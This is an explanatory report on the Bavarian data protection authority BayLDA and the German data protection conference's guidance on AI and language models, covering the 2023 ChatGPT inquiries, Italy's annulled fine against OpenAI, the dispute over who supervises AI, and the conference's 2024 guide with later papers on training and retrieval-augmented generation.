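# The Bavarian data protection authority BayLDA and Germany's joint guidance on AI and large language models

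## What is BayLDA, and how do Germany's data protection authorities act together?

The Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht (BayLDA) is the data protection authority for companies, associations and other private bodies in Bavaria. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on handling information about people. Germany has 17 other authorities with the same task, one federal and the rest run by the states, and all 18 agree common positions in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the data protection conference. On 6 May 2024 the conference issued *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz*, a guide for organisations that use AI. A year earlier, several German authorities, including BayLDA, had begun examining OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Such work usually appears under the conference's name, so it is often hard to tell what BayLDA contributed.

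BayLDA is based in Ansbach, and its president is Michael Will. According to its latest annual report, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), four authorities of equal rank share data protection supervision in Bavaria. BayLDA supervises software companies in Munich, for example. The Bavarian State Commissioner for Data Protection, an office outsiders easily confuse with BayLDA, supervises Munich's schools and city administration. The other two supervise private broadcasting and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk.

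### The GDPR's terms in one example

Office staff at a heating firm in Augsburg might paste customers' emails into a chatbot to draft replies. These emails contain personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or could be. A boiler's serial number is personal data even without a name if the firm can connect it to the customer.

The firm is the controller because it decides why and how to process the emails, and it is responsible for what happens to them. The company that runs the chatbot is a processor as long as it handles the emails only on the firm's behalf. If it kept them to train its next model, it would be pursuing its own purpose and would become a controller for that use.

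The GDPR also forbids the firm to process personal data without a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest holds only if the customers' own interests do not outweigh the firm's. Before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, the firm has to write an impact assessment. Using the chatbot to answer questions about boilers would probably not require one, but using it to rank job applicants probably would. BayLDA's *13. Tätigkeitsbericht 2023* (2024) states that companies using AI regularly have to examine whether they need an assessment.

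If the firm opens a branch in Salzburg and uses the chatbot there too, the case becomes cross-border. BayLDA then becomes the lead authority because the firm's main establishment is in Bavaria, and its Austrian counterpart takes part. By its own count, BayLDA took part in 704 cross-border procedures in 2025. It led 18 of the 162 that began that year.

The chatbot uses a large language model, which breaks text into small pieces, converts them into numbers and calculates which piece is likely to come next. It adds that piece and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. Personal data can therefore enter through the training text or through what users type, and can reappear in the answers, sometimes as false statements about real people.

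### How the conference adopts a position

The conference works mostly informally, under rules its members adopted. The DSK's *Geschäftsordnung* (2023) lists as members the federal commissioner, the state commissioners and, separately, the president of BayLDA. The federation and each state have one vote, which makes 17 votes for 18 authorities, so BayLDA and the Bavarian State Commissioner share one. Minutes of the DSK (2026) record a unanimous decision with 17 votes in favour. The details here follow the November 2023 text of the rules. The conference amended them again in February 2024, and HBDI's *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a reform paper by the Hessian data protection commissioner, cites the amended version.

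A position normally starts in a working group. The members' deputies then try to agree on it at a preliminary meeting, and the members usually vote without debate on whatever the deputies agree on. The members aim for consensus, but if they can't reach it, they decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. Resolutions on questions of policy generally need at least 12 votes. Between meetings the members can vote in writing, and a member who doesn't reply counts as abstaining.

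An outvoted member can ask the conference to name it as a dissenter in the published document. If a guide names no dissenters, nobody asked to be named, but some authorities may not have voted for the guide, and some may not have helped draft it.

### What legal force a guide has

The rules distinguish several kinds of document. The conference interprets data protection law in a decision (*Beschluss*). A guide (*Orientierungshilfe*), such as the one from May 2024, gives practical help to controllers, processors, manufacturers and the public.

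The authorities treat a guide as a commitment to one another. In their joint reform paper, *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, June 2026), the state authorities write that they accept majority decisions and base their supervision on them, but that an authority with serious objections can opt out through an explicit vote with reasons. They also ask for majority decisions to become binding, at least on matters that the law regulates uniformly across Germany, which suggests that the decisions are not binding now.

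A company does not infringe the GDPR merely by departing from a guide. But the guide shows how its authority will probably interpret the law, so a company that ignores it should be ready to justify its approach. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, also treats guides as non-binding. It sees a danger in the reform, because members who could not agree might resort to guides if only formal decisions bound the authorities.

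Courts have even more freedom to depart from the guidance. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on complaints about the credit agency Schufa. According to BayLDA, the court held that judges must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint, including its substance. Judges therefore do not have to follow the guidance, though they may find its reasoning persuasive.

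### The AI working group and the European board

The conference first dealt with AI through a task force, which it turned into a permanent working group at the end of 2024, chaired jointly by Rhineland-Palatinate and Baden-Württemberg. Baden-Württemberg's authority announced the shared chair on 15 November 2024, according to the legal information service DataGuidance (2024). The data protection commissioner of Rhineland-Palatinate, LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz, says the group's subjects include collecting and preparing training data, training with personal data, and measures to reduce risk. In minutes of the DSK (2025), the chair said that the group should handle AI questions across all specialist fields and had already been assigned papers to write, including one on transparency.

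These accounts of the group's founding name its two chairs but mention no role for BayLDA as a member or drafter. This is weak evidence about whether BayLDA took part, because the conference does not publish the minutes of its working groups, and an authority could write much of a paper there without any public record of it.

The German authorities also have influence through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's authorities agree how to apply the GDPR. Germany has 18 authorities but only one vote on the board. The federal commissioner represents the country, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, elects the head of a state authority as deputy. Expert subgroups develop the board's guidelines. Germany sends one federal and one state representative to each subgroup, plus a deputy from another state authority, and all of them are supposed to speak for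 Germany as a whole. Under the rules of the DSK, they must respect the conference's common positions. Where none exists, they present the majority view along with any dissent. If they cannot agree among themselves during a meeting, they stay neutral for the time being.

In 2025 BayLDA provided the state representative in two subgroups of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), one on international data transfers and one on compliance, e-government and health. A third, the technology subgroup, handles the board's drafts on generative AI and on how the GDPR fits together with the EU's AI Act, according to the DSK's 2026 minutes. BayLDA says that it tries to take part even where it has no seat, mainly by joining the discussion among the German authorities and contributing to guidelines and other drafts. This is a plausible way to influence the EDPB's work, since the German representatives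 have to present those views in the subgroup. But this is BayLDA's own account, and outsiders cannot tell which parts of an EDPB guideline came from BayLDA.

### The dispute over who supervises AI

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and required Germany to name authorities to oversee the market for AI systems. It leaves the GDPR almost unchanged, so BayLDA would keep checking AI that processes personal data whichever authorities Germany named. The dispute concerned only the new oversight tasks.

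BayLDA wanted one authority to handle both kinds of supervision. In early 2024 it regretted that Germany had only vague ideas about how to divide the tasks while Italy and France were already preparing. The federal government leaned towards the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for sectors including energy and telecommunications networks. Will called this idea counterproductive in BayLDA's press release *Starthilfe aus Ansbach zu KI & Datenschutz* (9 August 2024). He argued that AI regularly raises data protection questions in practice, so split supervision would bring companies more bureaucracy and almost inevitably legal uncertainty. The heating firm in Augsburg, for example, might have to explain the same chatbot to two authorities.

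A study published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2024), a private foundation, argued the opposite. It argued that giving AI supervision to the federal data protection commissioner would not combine AI and data protection supervision for most private companies, because they would still answer to a state authority on data protection. The study also warned of a conflict of interest between supervising AI and protecting the fundamental rights of the people the data is about. It recommended the Federal Network Agency if the government saw AI supervision mainly as the regulation of products and markets.

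The study's point about split responsibility does not fully answer Will's. If BayLDA had taken on AI Act tasks itself, a possibility it had raised, a Bavarian company would indeed have had one supervisor. But every state would then have had its own AI supervisor, for products that providers sell across the whole country. The federal government (Bundesregierung) stressed this concern when it defended its bill in parliament, saying that the agency would pool expertise on AI, coordinate the other authorities involved and make sure that they applied the law uniformly. Which arrangement seems better depends largely on whether one considers the company that uses a system or the system itself.

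Parliament sided with the government in June 2026, according to ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). In an accompanying resolution, the Bundestag (2026) called for efficient and uniform market surveillance. The industry association Bitkom welcomed the choice as pragmatic, but warned in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* of a patchwork if the 16 states took different approaches, for instance to AI in their own public bodies.

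The act took effect on 29 July 2026. Since then, the Bundesnetzagentur has been Germany's market surveillance authority under the AI Act, its single point of contact and the place for complaints, as the agency announced (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Section 2 of the act makes the agency responsible unless the act provides otherwise (Bundesgesetzblatt, *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz*, 2026). So in December 2026 a private company in Bavaria generally deals with the Bundesnetzagentur on the AI Act and with BayLDA on the GDPR. Will opposed this split, and after four months it is too early to judge whether it causes the trouble he predicted.

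### The reform planned for 2027

The case for a single federal authority is not limited to AI. In March 2025 BayLDA's *14. Tätigkeitsbericht 2024* (2025) already noted proposals to move all supervision of companies and associations from the states to the federation. In the federal coalition agreement, the governing parties promise to bundle responsibilities in the interest of business. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments set a deadline of 31 December 2027 for the federation to reform data protection supervision of the private sector, in consultation with the states. In March 2026 BayLDA could still see no concrete and workable model, and said it would use the year to campaign for the federal structure.

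In the June 2026 paper, the state authorities propose an alternative that would give the conference a basis in federal law, a permanent secretariat and binding majority votes. Under a "one for all" principle, one authority's examination of a matter would count nationwide wherever the law is the same across Germany. They support a similar bill that Hamburg has brought to the Bundesrat. They would also hand some tasks to the federal commissioner, including cases against companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it. OpenAI was such a company in spring 2023, so under this plan a similar inquiry today would probably start with the federal commissioner.

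The German authorities' case against full centralisation rests largely on workload. They received well over 60,000 complaints in 2025, more than half of them about private bodies, and someone has to examine each one. BayLDA alone registered 9,746 complaints and tip-offs, 61 per cent more than in 2024, and it attributes part of the rise to people using language models to write their complaints. A federal authority would need about as many staff to handle the same cases. But the authorities are defending their own existence, and the staffing argument doesn't settle whether one office would interpret the law more consistently than 18. They call the charge of inconsistency a myth and cite the small number of rulings by the Federal Administrative Court, which is weak evidence because few companies take a dispute that far.

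Bavaria will chair the conference in 2027, when these decisions fall due. The reform deadline is 31 December, the last day of its term. The chair rotates among the states in alphabetical order each calendar year, and the state holding it sets the agenda, leads the meetings and represents the conference in public. BayLDA expects considerable difficulty preparing for the role, because the draft state budget for 2026 and 2027 provides no additional posts and less money for travel and training.

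## What did the authorities ask OpenAI, and what part did BayLDA take?

In April 2023, several German state authorities sent OpenAI a questionnaire about how ChatGPT handles personal data, and in October they sent 79 more questions. BayLDA says it took part in the examination, but no known letter or statement shows whether it put its own questions to OpenAI. No result of the German examination is public. Italy's authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Irish authority had become responsible for the company.

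### From the Italian ban to the German questionnaires

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The Italian data protection authority (the Garante) read about the fault in the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (Garante Privacy, 2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI had supplied information and offered to cooperate. In return, OpenAI had to take several measures, including running an information campaign in the Italian mass media by 15 May. The dates appear in the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), which later heard OpenAI's appeal.

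Members of the German parliament asked the federal government whether it planned to block ChatGPT too. In a June 2023 reply published by the Bundestag, the government said any measures against OpenAI were up to the independent data protection authorities.

Those authorities had already started their examination. On 14 April the Thuringian commissioner, Lutz Hasse, said in TLfDI's press release *ChatGPT* (2023) that the state authorities were responsible and that the data protection conference was coordinating their work. They would first gather information and evaluate it together. Hasse declined to give a legal assessment before then because he still needed information about ChatGPT's data sources, its algorithms and any transfer of data to third parties with commercial interests.

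Several authorities could act at once because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority. Each authority in the EU could enforce the GDPR in its own territory, and in Germany the state authorities had this power.

Schleswig-Holstein's authority published the questionnaire on 19 April, after a freedom of information request for it. An English summary, DataGuidance's *Schleswig-Holstein*, names Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate among the authorities involved. OpenAI had until 11 June to reply, according to The Journal's *Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*.

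OpenAI replied, but its answers are not public, and the only clue to their content is the authorities' second questionnaire. Dieter Kugelmann, who headed both the Rhineland-Palatinate authority and the conference's AI task force, drew it up, and several German authorities sent it to OpenAI. A law firm's newsletter, Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), describes its main subjects: whether ChatGPT processes personal data lawfully, how it treats sensitive data, and whether people can see, correct and delete what OpenAI holds about them. The count of 79 questions comes from IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023), a notice by an association of privacy professionals.

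### What the questions tested

The April questions covered collecting personal data from publicly accessible sources, using it for training, storing it, and processing the data of ChatGPT's users. The authorities also asked about storage periods, security, transfers outside the EU, and further use of the data by other services.

The EDPB's ChatGPT task force, in which the national authorities shared information about their cases, addressed many of the same issues in an interim report in May 2024. Its findings were preliminary because the national investigations were still running. But the task force did reject the argument that a company can be excused for breaching the GDPR because compliance is technically impossible.

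An invented example illustrates what the authorities wanted to know. A choir in Würzburg posts a newsletter wishing a named singer a quick recovery from heart surgery, and a program collecting training data copies the page.

**Source and legal basis.** The singer has not consented to the copying or the training, so OpenAI has to rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis. A company that copies billions of pages does not know who appears on them and cannot consider each person's situation, so it can only weigh interests for whole classes of people and sources. The authorities therefore needed to know where the data came from. The task force did not decide whether OpenAI's interest was sufficient, but it suggested safeguards that could help OpenAI's case, such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training.

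**Sensitive data.** The newsletter also contains information about the singer's health. The GDPR gives special protection to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, and a controller may process them only under one of a few exceptions. One covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. Here the choir, rather than the singer, published the news, and the task force stressed that public availability alone does not satisfy the exception. Sensitive data are also difficult to filter out, because a program that searches for the names of diseases would miss a sentence like "she'll be back on stage once the stitches are out". This may be why the authorities asked in October whether ChatGPT reliably recognises personal data.

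**Accuracy.** Controllers must keep personal data accurate, and must correct or erase data that is wrong. Asked about the singer, a language model might answer that she died after the operation, because many texts about heart surgery continue that way. OpenAI would have no database entry with a false date of death to correct. The task force wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be wrong, but held that such warnings do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

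The task force accepted that OpenAI does not necessarily train the model to give accurate information, but pointed out that users will probably take what they read about a person as fact. This weakens the objection that a text generator only produces likely text and makes no factual claim about anyone. From the singer's side the task force's point is hard to dispute, since a warning on the screen does not stop her neighbours believing she is dead. However, the task force did not name any measure that would be enough, so OpenAI had a clear duty but no agreed way to fulfil it.

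A controller normally has to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. OpenAI has no contact with the singer and probably doesn't know that its training data includes information about her. The GDPR makes an exception where informing each person would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the controller then has to protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.

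If she learns of it anyway and asks for deletion, OpenAI can remove the newsletter from its stored training texts, but the trained model stays the same because training has spread the newsletter's influence across the model's settings. OpenAI could block answers that contain her name, which would also leave the settings unchanged, or retrain the model without the newsletter at great expense. The task force observed that OpenAI steered users towards deletion where OpenAI considered correction technically unfeasible.

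**Children** get special protection under the GDPR. Where an online service relies on a child's consent, a parent has to agree if the child is below a certain age, which is 16 in Germany. A chatbot receives only typed text and can't reliably tell a 12-year-old from an adult. Checking ages properly usually means collecting more personal data from everyone, such as an identity document.

Marit Hansen, Schleswig-Holstein's commissioner, wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out an impact assessment. Describing risks in advance is harder for a general chatbot than for a payroll program, because people use the chatbot for school essays, medical worries and job applications, and its provider has to guess what those uses will be. The assessment would still have been valuable to the authorities, because it would have shown which risks OpenAI had recognised before it released ChatGPT on 30 November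 2022.

### What BayLDA says about its part

According to the foreword to its annual report for 2023, BayLDA took part in the examination in spring 2023 with other German and European authorities, and was still following the proceedings when it presented the report in February 2024. The examination dealt only with what the GDPR requires when AI applications process personal data, so it did not cover questions outside data protection, such as copyright in the training texts.

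It is unclear how BayLDA "took part". It may have sent OpenAI the joint questionnaire under its own name, commented on a draft, or helped to evaluate the answers. The published accounts of the questionnaires name Schleswig-Holstein, Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate, but none names BayLDA. No BayLDA letter, press statement or interview from 2023 has been found that clarifies its role.

It seems unlikely that BayLDA sent OpenAI a separate set of questions. Rhineland-Palatinate coordinated the German authorities in the case, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Rheinland-Palatinate DPA second request to OpenAI on ChatGPT's personal data processing*, and the point of coordinating was to avoid parallel inquiries. BayLDA was also badly short of staff. It reported that it could not deal with more than a third of incoming complaints within the three months the GDPR allows,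 and that its advice to companies and associations had almost stopped. It therefore had good reason to rely on a joint questionnaire. This evidence is only circumstantial, and a letter in BayLDA's files could still show that it sent its own questions.

### What OpenAI's move to Ireland changed

OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland, on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault. Registration alone did not give OpenAI a lead authority, because the GDPR requires an establishment to carry on real activity through stable arrangements. OpenAI opened a Dublin office that September and then emailed users to say that the Irish company would provide ChatGPT in Europe from 15 February 2024, as ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. On that day the Irish Data Protection Commission formally notified OpenAI that it recognised the establishment.

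Since then Ireland has been the lead authority for ChatGPT. The German authorities can comment on Ireland's draft decisions and object to them, but they can't normally fine OpenAI for processing that affects people across the EU. They can still act on their own mainly in cases confined to their territory and to impose urgent provisional measures.

It was less clear what would happen to inquiries already under way. Loschelder had expected the German examination to continue after a move to Ireland, because it concerned how ChatGPT had worked up to then. The Garante reasoned similarly, sending Ireland the files on breaches it considered ongoing and keeping those on breaches it considered complete.

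On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros for the remaining breaches. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training began, had not informed people adequately and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI had also failed to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante and to run the information campaign ordered in April 2023. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online.

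OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the court in Rome decided the appeal on the first alone, that the Garante was no longer competent. The court relied mainly on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that set up in the EU while a case against them is pending. Under that opinion the case passes to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken its final decision. The court held that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed them over in February.

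The Garante argued that the opinion applied only to continuing breaches. The court read the word "mainly" in the relevant passage as leaving room for completed ones. It also considered the Garante's distinction unworkable, because a judge would have to examine the breach to determine who was allowed to examine it. The judgment of 18 March 2026 therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke the GDPR.

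The legal scholars Christakis and Monga dispute this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that Ireland's powers derive from OpenAI's Irish establishment and so can hardly cover conduct that ended before that establishment existed. If they are right, no authority can now act on the completed breaches of 2022 and 2023. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to take up the open allegations, according to its *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

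The wording of the EDPB opinion supports the court, since it refers to transferring any pending proceeding. But the opinion is not binding law, and the court did not explain how Ireland acquires power over the earlier conduct. The missing explanation matters most for single events such as the unreported fault. Where OpenAI still processes the same data in the same way, Ireland can examine the current practice. Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice of the European Union may have to decide the question.

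The ruling does not bind German authorities or courts, but a state authority that fined OpenAI today over its conduct in 2023 would have to expect the same objection.

### Where the proceedings stand in December 2026

Italy's fine is void. The court had suspended it in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount, and the judgment also ended that guarantee. The Garante had by then removed the decision from its website, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, but it is unclear whether it has.

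The German examination has no published outcome. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Germany* lists the Rhineland-Palatinate case as "under deliberation", and the latest event it records is the second questionnaire of October 2023. The court in Rome mentioned that other authorities had sent Ireland their files on OpenAI but did not name those authorities, so it is unclear whether the German files were included. It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever answered the 79 questions.

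No formal Irish inquiry into OpenAI is publicly known, though one may exist. Ireland's Data Protection Commission does much of its work on AI outside such inquiries. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary engagement, in which the Commission tries to influence products before companies launch them in Europe.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that several global technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages obtained through AI agents. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR and threatens further action if the companies revive those plans. The statement doesn't name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is one of them.

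## What does the 2024 guide require of an organisation that uses a language model?

The 2024 guide requires an organisation to define the purpose of a language model before adopting it, find a legal basis for every step that involves personal data, and check the model's results before using them. A person must make any decision with legal effect and be free to depart from the model's suggestion. The guide gives less help on which legal basis applies and on how to correct or delete data inside a model. The conference published two further AI guides in 2025 but has not revised this one.

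### Whom the guide addresses

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024) is mainly for controllers that want to use AI, both companies and public authorities. It focuses on language models, which had attracted most of the interest since 2023. Training is not its focus, but developers can learn from it what their customers should look for in a product. The guide does not bind companies, but "must" generally restates a duty under the GDPR, while "should" usually marks advice.

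According to the Datenschutzkonferenz's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz datenschutzkonform einsetzen* (2024), the conference's AI task force, chaired by Rhineland-Palatinate, drafted the guide while it was also examining ChatGPT. The press release names no other authority as a drafter, so BayLDA's contribution to the text remains unknown.

The guide works as a checklist of 24 points. Twelve cover choosing an application, before the organisation signs a contract. Eight cover introducing it, and four cover using it.

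One of the guide's examples is a prompt asking for a job reference that rates a customer adviser at a named car dealership in the "satisfactory" range. The prompt doesn't name the adviser, but it can still be personal data if someone can tell which company entered it and when. Suppose the dealership employs four customer advisers and only one left in June. A prompt from June then reveals that this person's employer considered their work mediocre.

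### Choosing an application

The dealership should first write down what it wants the application for, because nobody can check whether the application needs personal data without knowing its purpose. "Office work" would be too vague. "Drafting references for departing staff" would be specific enough to show that the application needs the adviser's duties and dates of employment but not a home address. Some uses, such as a geological survey's re-evaluation of old maps of mineral deposits, involve no personal data and fall outside data protection law.

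The dealership needs a legal basis for each processing step, including entering the manager's notes, sending them to the provider and generating the draft. The employment relationship is an obvious candidate, since departing employees in Germany have a right to a reference. But the reference doesn't have to be written with AI, so the dealership would still have to explain why it needs to send their data to a chatbot provider.

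The guide does not settle such questions. It lists areas where the answer may differ, such as personnel, health care and consumer contracts, and refers readers to an overview by Baden-Württemberg's authority, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*. A short checklist could hardly cover every sector, but the guide leaves a central question to a single authority's paper, which it describes as a discussion paper. A company in Bavaria cannot assume that BayLDA agrees with everything in that paper.

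Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, with exceptions such as consent. The Datenschutzkonferenz considers it a breach, for example, if a recruitment tool evaluates all the applications for a job and sends out the interview invitations by itself. It doesn't explain why an invitation has legal effect. An applicant who isn't invited has arguably lost no legal right, but losing the chance of a job is plausibly a similarly significant effect.

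Having a recruiter approve the tool's list would not be enough if she had one afternoon to read 300 applications. Lack of staff, time pressure or ignorance of how the AI reached its result must not lead people to accept its suggestions unchecked. The conference sets no minimum time per application, so employers have to decide how to show that their recruiters really make the decisions.

The job reference is less of a problem because the manager chooses the grade and the model only supplies the wording. If the dealership let the model derive the grade from sales figures, the reference would be much closer to the recruitment tool.

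**Closed and open systems.** In a closed system, data stay in a technically sealed environment, only a small, defined group has access, and the provider does not train on what users enter. An open system can be reached by anyone over the internet, for example as a cloud service. The terms do not refer to whether the software is open source. Inputs to an open system leave the user's protected area, and some applications may reuse them to answer other people's questions. The system may also transfer data outside the EU. If it searches the internet, it may link a prompt that contains no name to a person. With the job reference, for example, it might find the adviser's name on the dealership's website.

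The conference therefore prefers closed systems. But many business subscriptions don't fit the description of either an open or a closed system, because they run in the provider's cloud but only the customer's staff can use them, and the contract may rule out training. A company will probably learn more by checking each property separately than by deciding which label applies.

The dealership also has to find out whether the provider trains its models on inputs and outputs and whether customers can refuse. If they can't, training on personal data needs its own legal basis, which would be hard to find for a former employee's grade. Users should be able to decide whether the application saves their past prompts, especially when several employees share it. The dealership's data protection officer should take part in choosing the application, and the dealership has to consider whether to involve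 the works council.

### Introducing it

If the dealership runs a model on its own servers purely for its own purposes, it is normally the sole controller. If it uses a provider's cloud application for those purposes, the provider is often a processor, and the two then need a data processing contract.

Joint control is harder to recognise. Five dealerships that pool their old references to train a shared drafting tool would probably be joint controllers, because they shape the purposes and means together and the processing could not take place without their combined contributions. A dealership could be a joint controller even if it never sees the others' references. The five would have to agree on who informs people and who answers their requests. Each would also need its own legal basis, and so would the exchange of references among them.

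Before processing begins, the controller has to assess the risk in general terms to see whether it needs an impact assessment. The Datenschutzkonferenz expects that AI applications will often require one, though a dealership that drafts a few references a year may not. Either way, the controller depends on the provider for information about how the system works, so it should get that information before buying.

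The conference assumes that staff in many companies and authorities already use AI without permission. Employers should therefore issue written instructions on which applications staff may use and for what, preferably with examples of permitted and forbidden uses. They should also provide work accounts and devices, because private ones make it possible to profile individual employees. Unless the application runs on the employer's own servers, account names should not contain employees' names, and staff should register with an email address that belongs to a function, such as the personnel office. If the provider asks for a mobile number, the employer has to supply a phone. The employer can also switch off AI training and the storage of past prompts before staff start using the application.

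In the job reference example, the functional address protects the employee who types the prompt. But it usually contains the company's name, so the provider can see which dealership the prompt comes from, and this can make the prompt personal data about the adviser. Removing the dealership's name from the text would therefore achieve little. The conference doesn't discuss this side effect.

### Using it

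When the dealership enters the adviser's data, it must be transparent with the adviser about how it uses them. If the manager adds that the adviser missed four months of work with a slipped disc, the prompt also contains health data, which the dealership may process only under one of the GDPR's narrow exceptions.

The guide gives unusually specific advice on one use of health data. A doctor who uses AI to detect skin cancer may be able to rely on the treatment contract as the legal basis if the application meets professional standards and is approved as a medical device. Otherwise, the doctor can explain how the application works and ask for the patient's explicit consent. Employers would benefit from equally concrete advice on legal bases for job references, but the guide gives none.

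A harmless prompt can also produce personal data. A request for two novels by Hermann Hesse returns nothing about a living person, but a football coach who asks for the best line-up gets an assessment of the players and may need a legal basis for it. The controller also has to tell the people concerned that their data is being processed, at least if the prompt sought information about a person or the controller goes on to use the output.

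Users must check results that contain personal data for accuracy before they process them further. If a dealership uses a model to draft a job reference for an adviser, the model might wrongly write that the adviser led a team, because many references mention leading one. The dealership has to find such a mistake before it issues the reference.

In another of the guide's examples, an application analyses a company's earlier successful applications and recommends choosing men for a vacancy. An employer that followed the advice would violate Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, and its processing of the applicants' gender would be unlawful. The bias in this example is explicit, but the Datenschutzkonferenz warns that results can discriminate even when no individual result shows it. If a model tended to call women "friendly" and men "assertive" in references, a manager who read only one would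 not notice the pattern. Detecting it would require comparing many references, and the guide offers no method for doing so.

### Correction and deletion

The dealership can easily correct a draft or delete a stored prompt. It is harder to correct or delete what a model learned in training, as with the invented singer from Würzburg whose illness was in the training data.

The Datenschutzkonferenz says controllers must be able to correct false personal data in an AI application, for instance by changing the data or by retraining or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning continues the training with a smaller set of additional texts. It can make the correct statement more likely, but it doesn't reliably remove the false one, and a differently worded question may still bring it out. The dealership normally has no access to the settings of a provider's model. If the provider is a processor, it must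 help the dealership fulfil people's rights, but the dealership remains responsible.

Deletion must make it permanently impossible to link the data to the person again. The conference holds that a filter blocking unwanted answers does not in general count as deletion, because the model may still have access to the data behind a blocked answer. It accepts that filters can protect people, but someone like the singer would normally still have a claim to deletion. The words "in general" suggest that a filter might sometimes be enough, but the guide gives no example.

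### How BayLDA used the guide in 2024

In 2024 BayLDA received a growing number of questions about how to use AI lawfully and how the AI Act relates to the GDPR. The cases came particularly from employment, and BayLDA could use the guide to handle many of them. This is some evidence that the guide was useful in practice, though BayLDA gives neither the number of cases nor their outcomes. The guide suits employment well because several of its examples concern applicants or staff.

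Other questions had no uniform answer in Germany or Europe. Companies typically used large language models from well-known providers, and it was often unclear whether these had been trained lawfully. BayLDA therefore had to ask how far a company must check this and what follows if the training was unlawful. Under the guide, controllers need only make sure that errors in training do not affect their own processing. The EDPB issued an opinion on these questions in December 2024, but much still depended on the individual case, so the conference's AI working group began applying the opinion to practical examples.

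### What the later papers add

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen* (June 2025) covers much of the technical side of training that the 2024 guide left out. It is mainly for manufacturers and developers and follows an AI system from design to operation. Where developers have to inform people about data collection, they must leave them enough time before training to object or ask for deletion. They may not collect data from websites that clearly refuse this use, for example in a robots.txt file, which gives instructions to automated visitors. They should prefer models that they can retrain quickly without a deleted person's data, if those models perform well enough. They should also test whether fine-tuning or "machine unlearning" (techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model) works in their case.

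This is much more concrete than the 2024 guide, and a company buying AI can use it to question suppliers. But the conference expressly excluded legal questions about the mass collection of training data. Bitkom's industry guide *Künstliche Intelligenz & Datenschutz* (2025) has a checklist with separate parts for training one's own models and for using AI systems.

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (October 2025) covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on a store of documents. In the typical system it describes, software divides the documents into short passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors and adds them to the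 prompt. The model writes its answer from this longer prompt, and its parameters do not change.

A dealership could keep its personnel records in such a store. If a record gave the adviser the wrong job title, the dealership could correct it, and the next draft would probably contain the right one. The dealership could also let only the personnel office access the records, whereas no one can set such limits within the language model. Because the facts come from the documents, a smaller model on the dealership's own servers might be enough.

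Even with this method, the model may rely on what it learned in training when a document contradicts it. It may also combine personal data from the store with data from its training, without any sign of this in the answer. Nor does the method remedy unlawful training of the model. The Datenschutzkonferenz concluded that the implementation of people's rights to correction and deletion in AI models, especially large language models, was "largely unsolved".

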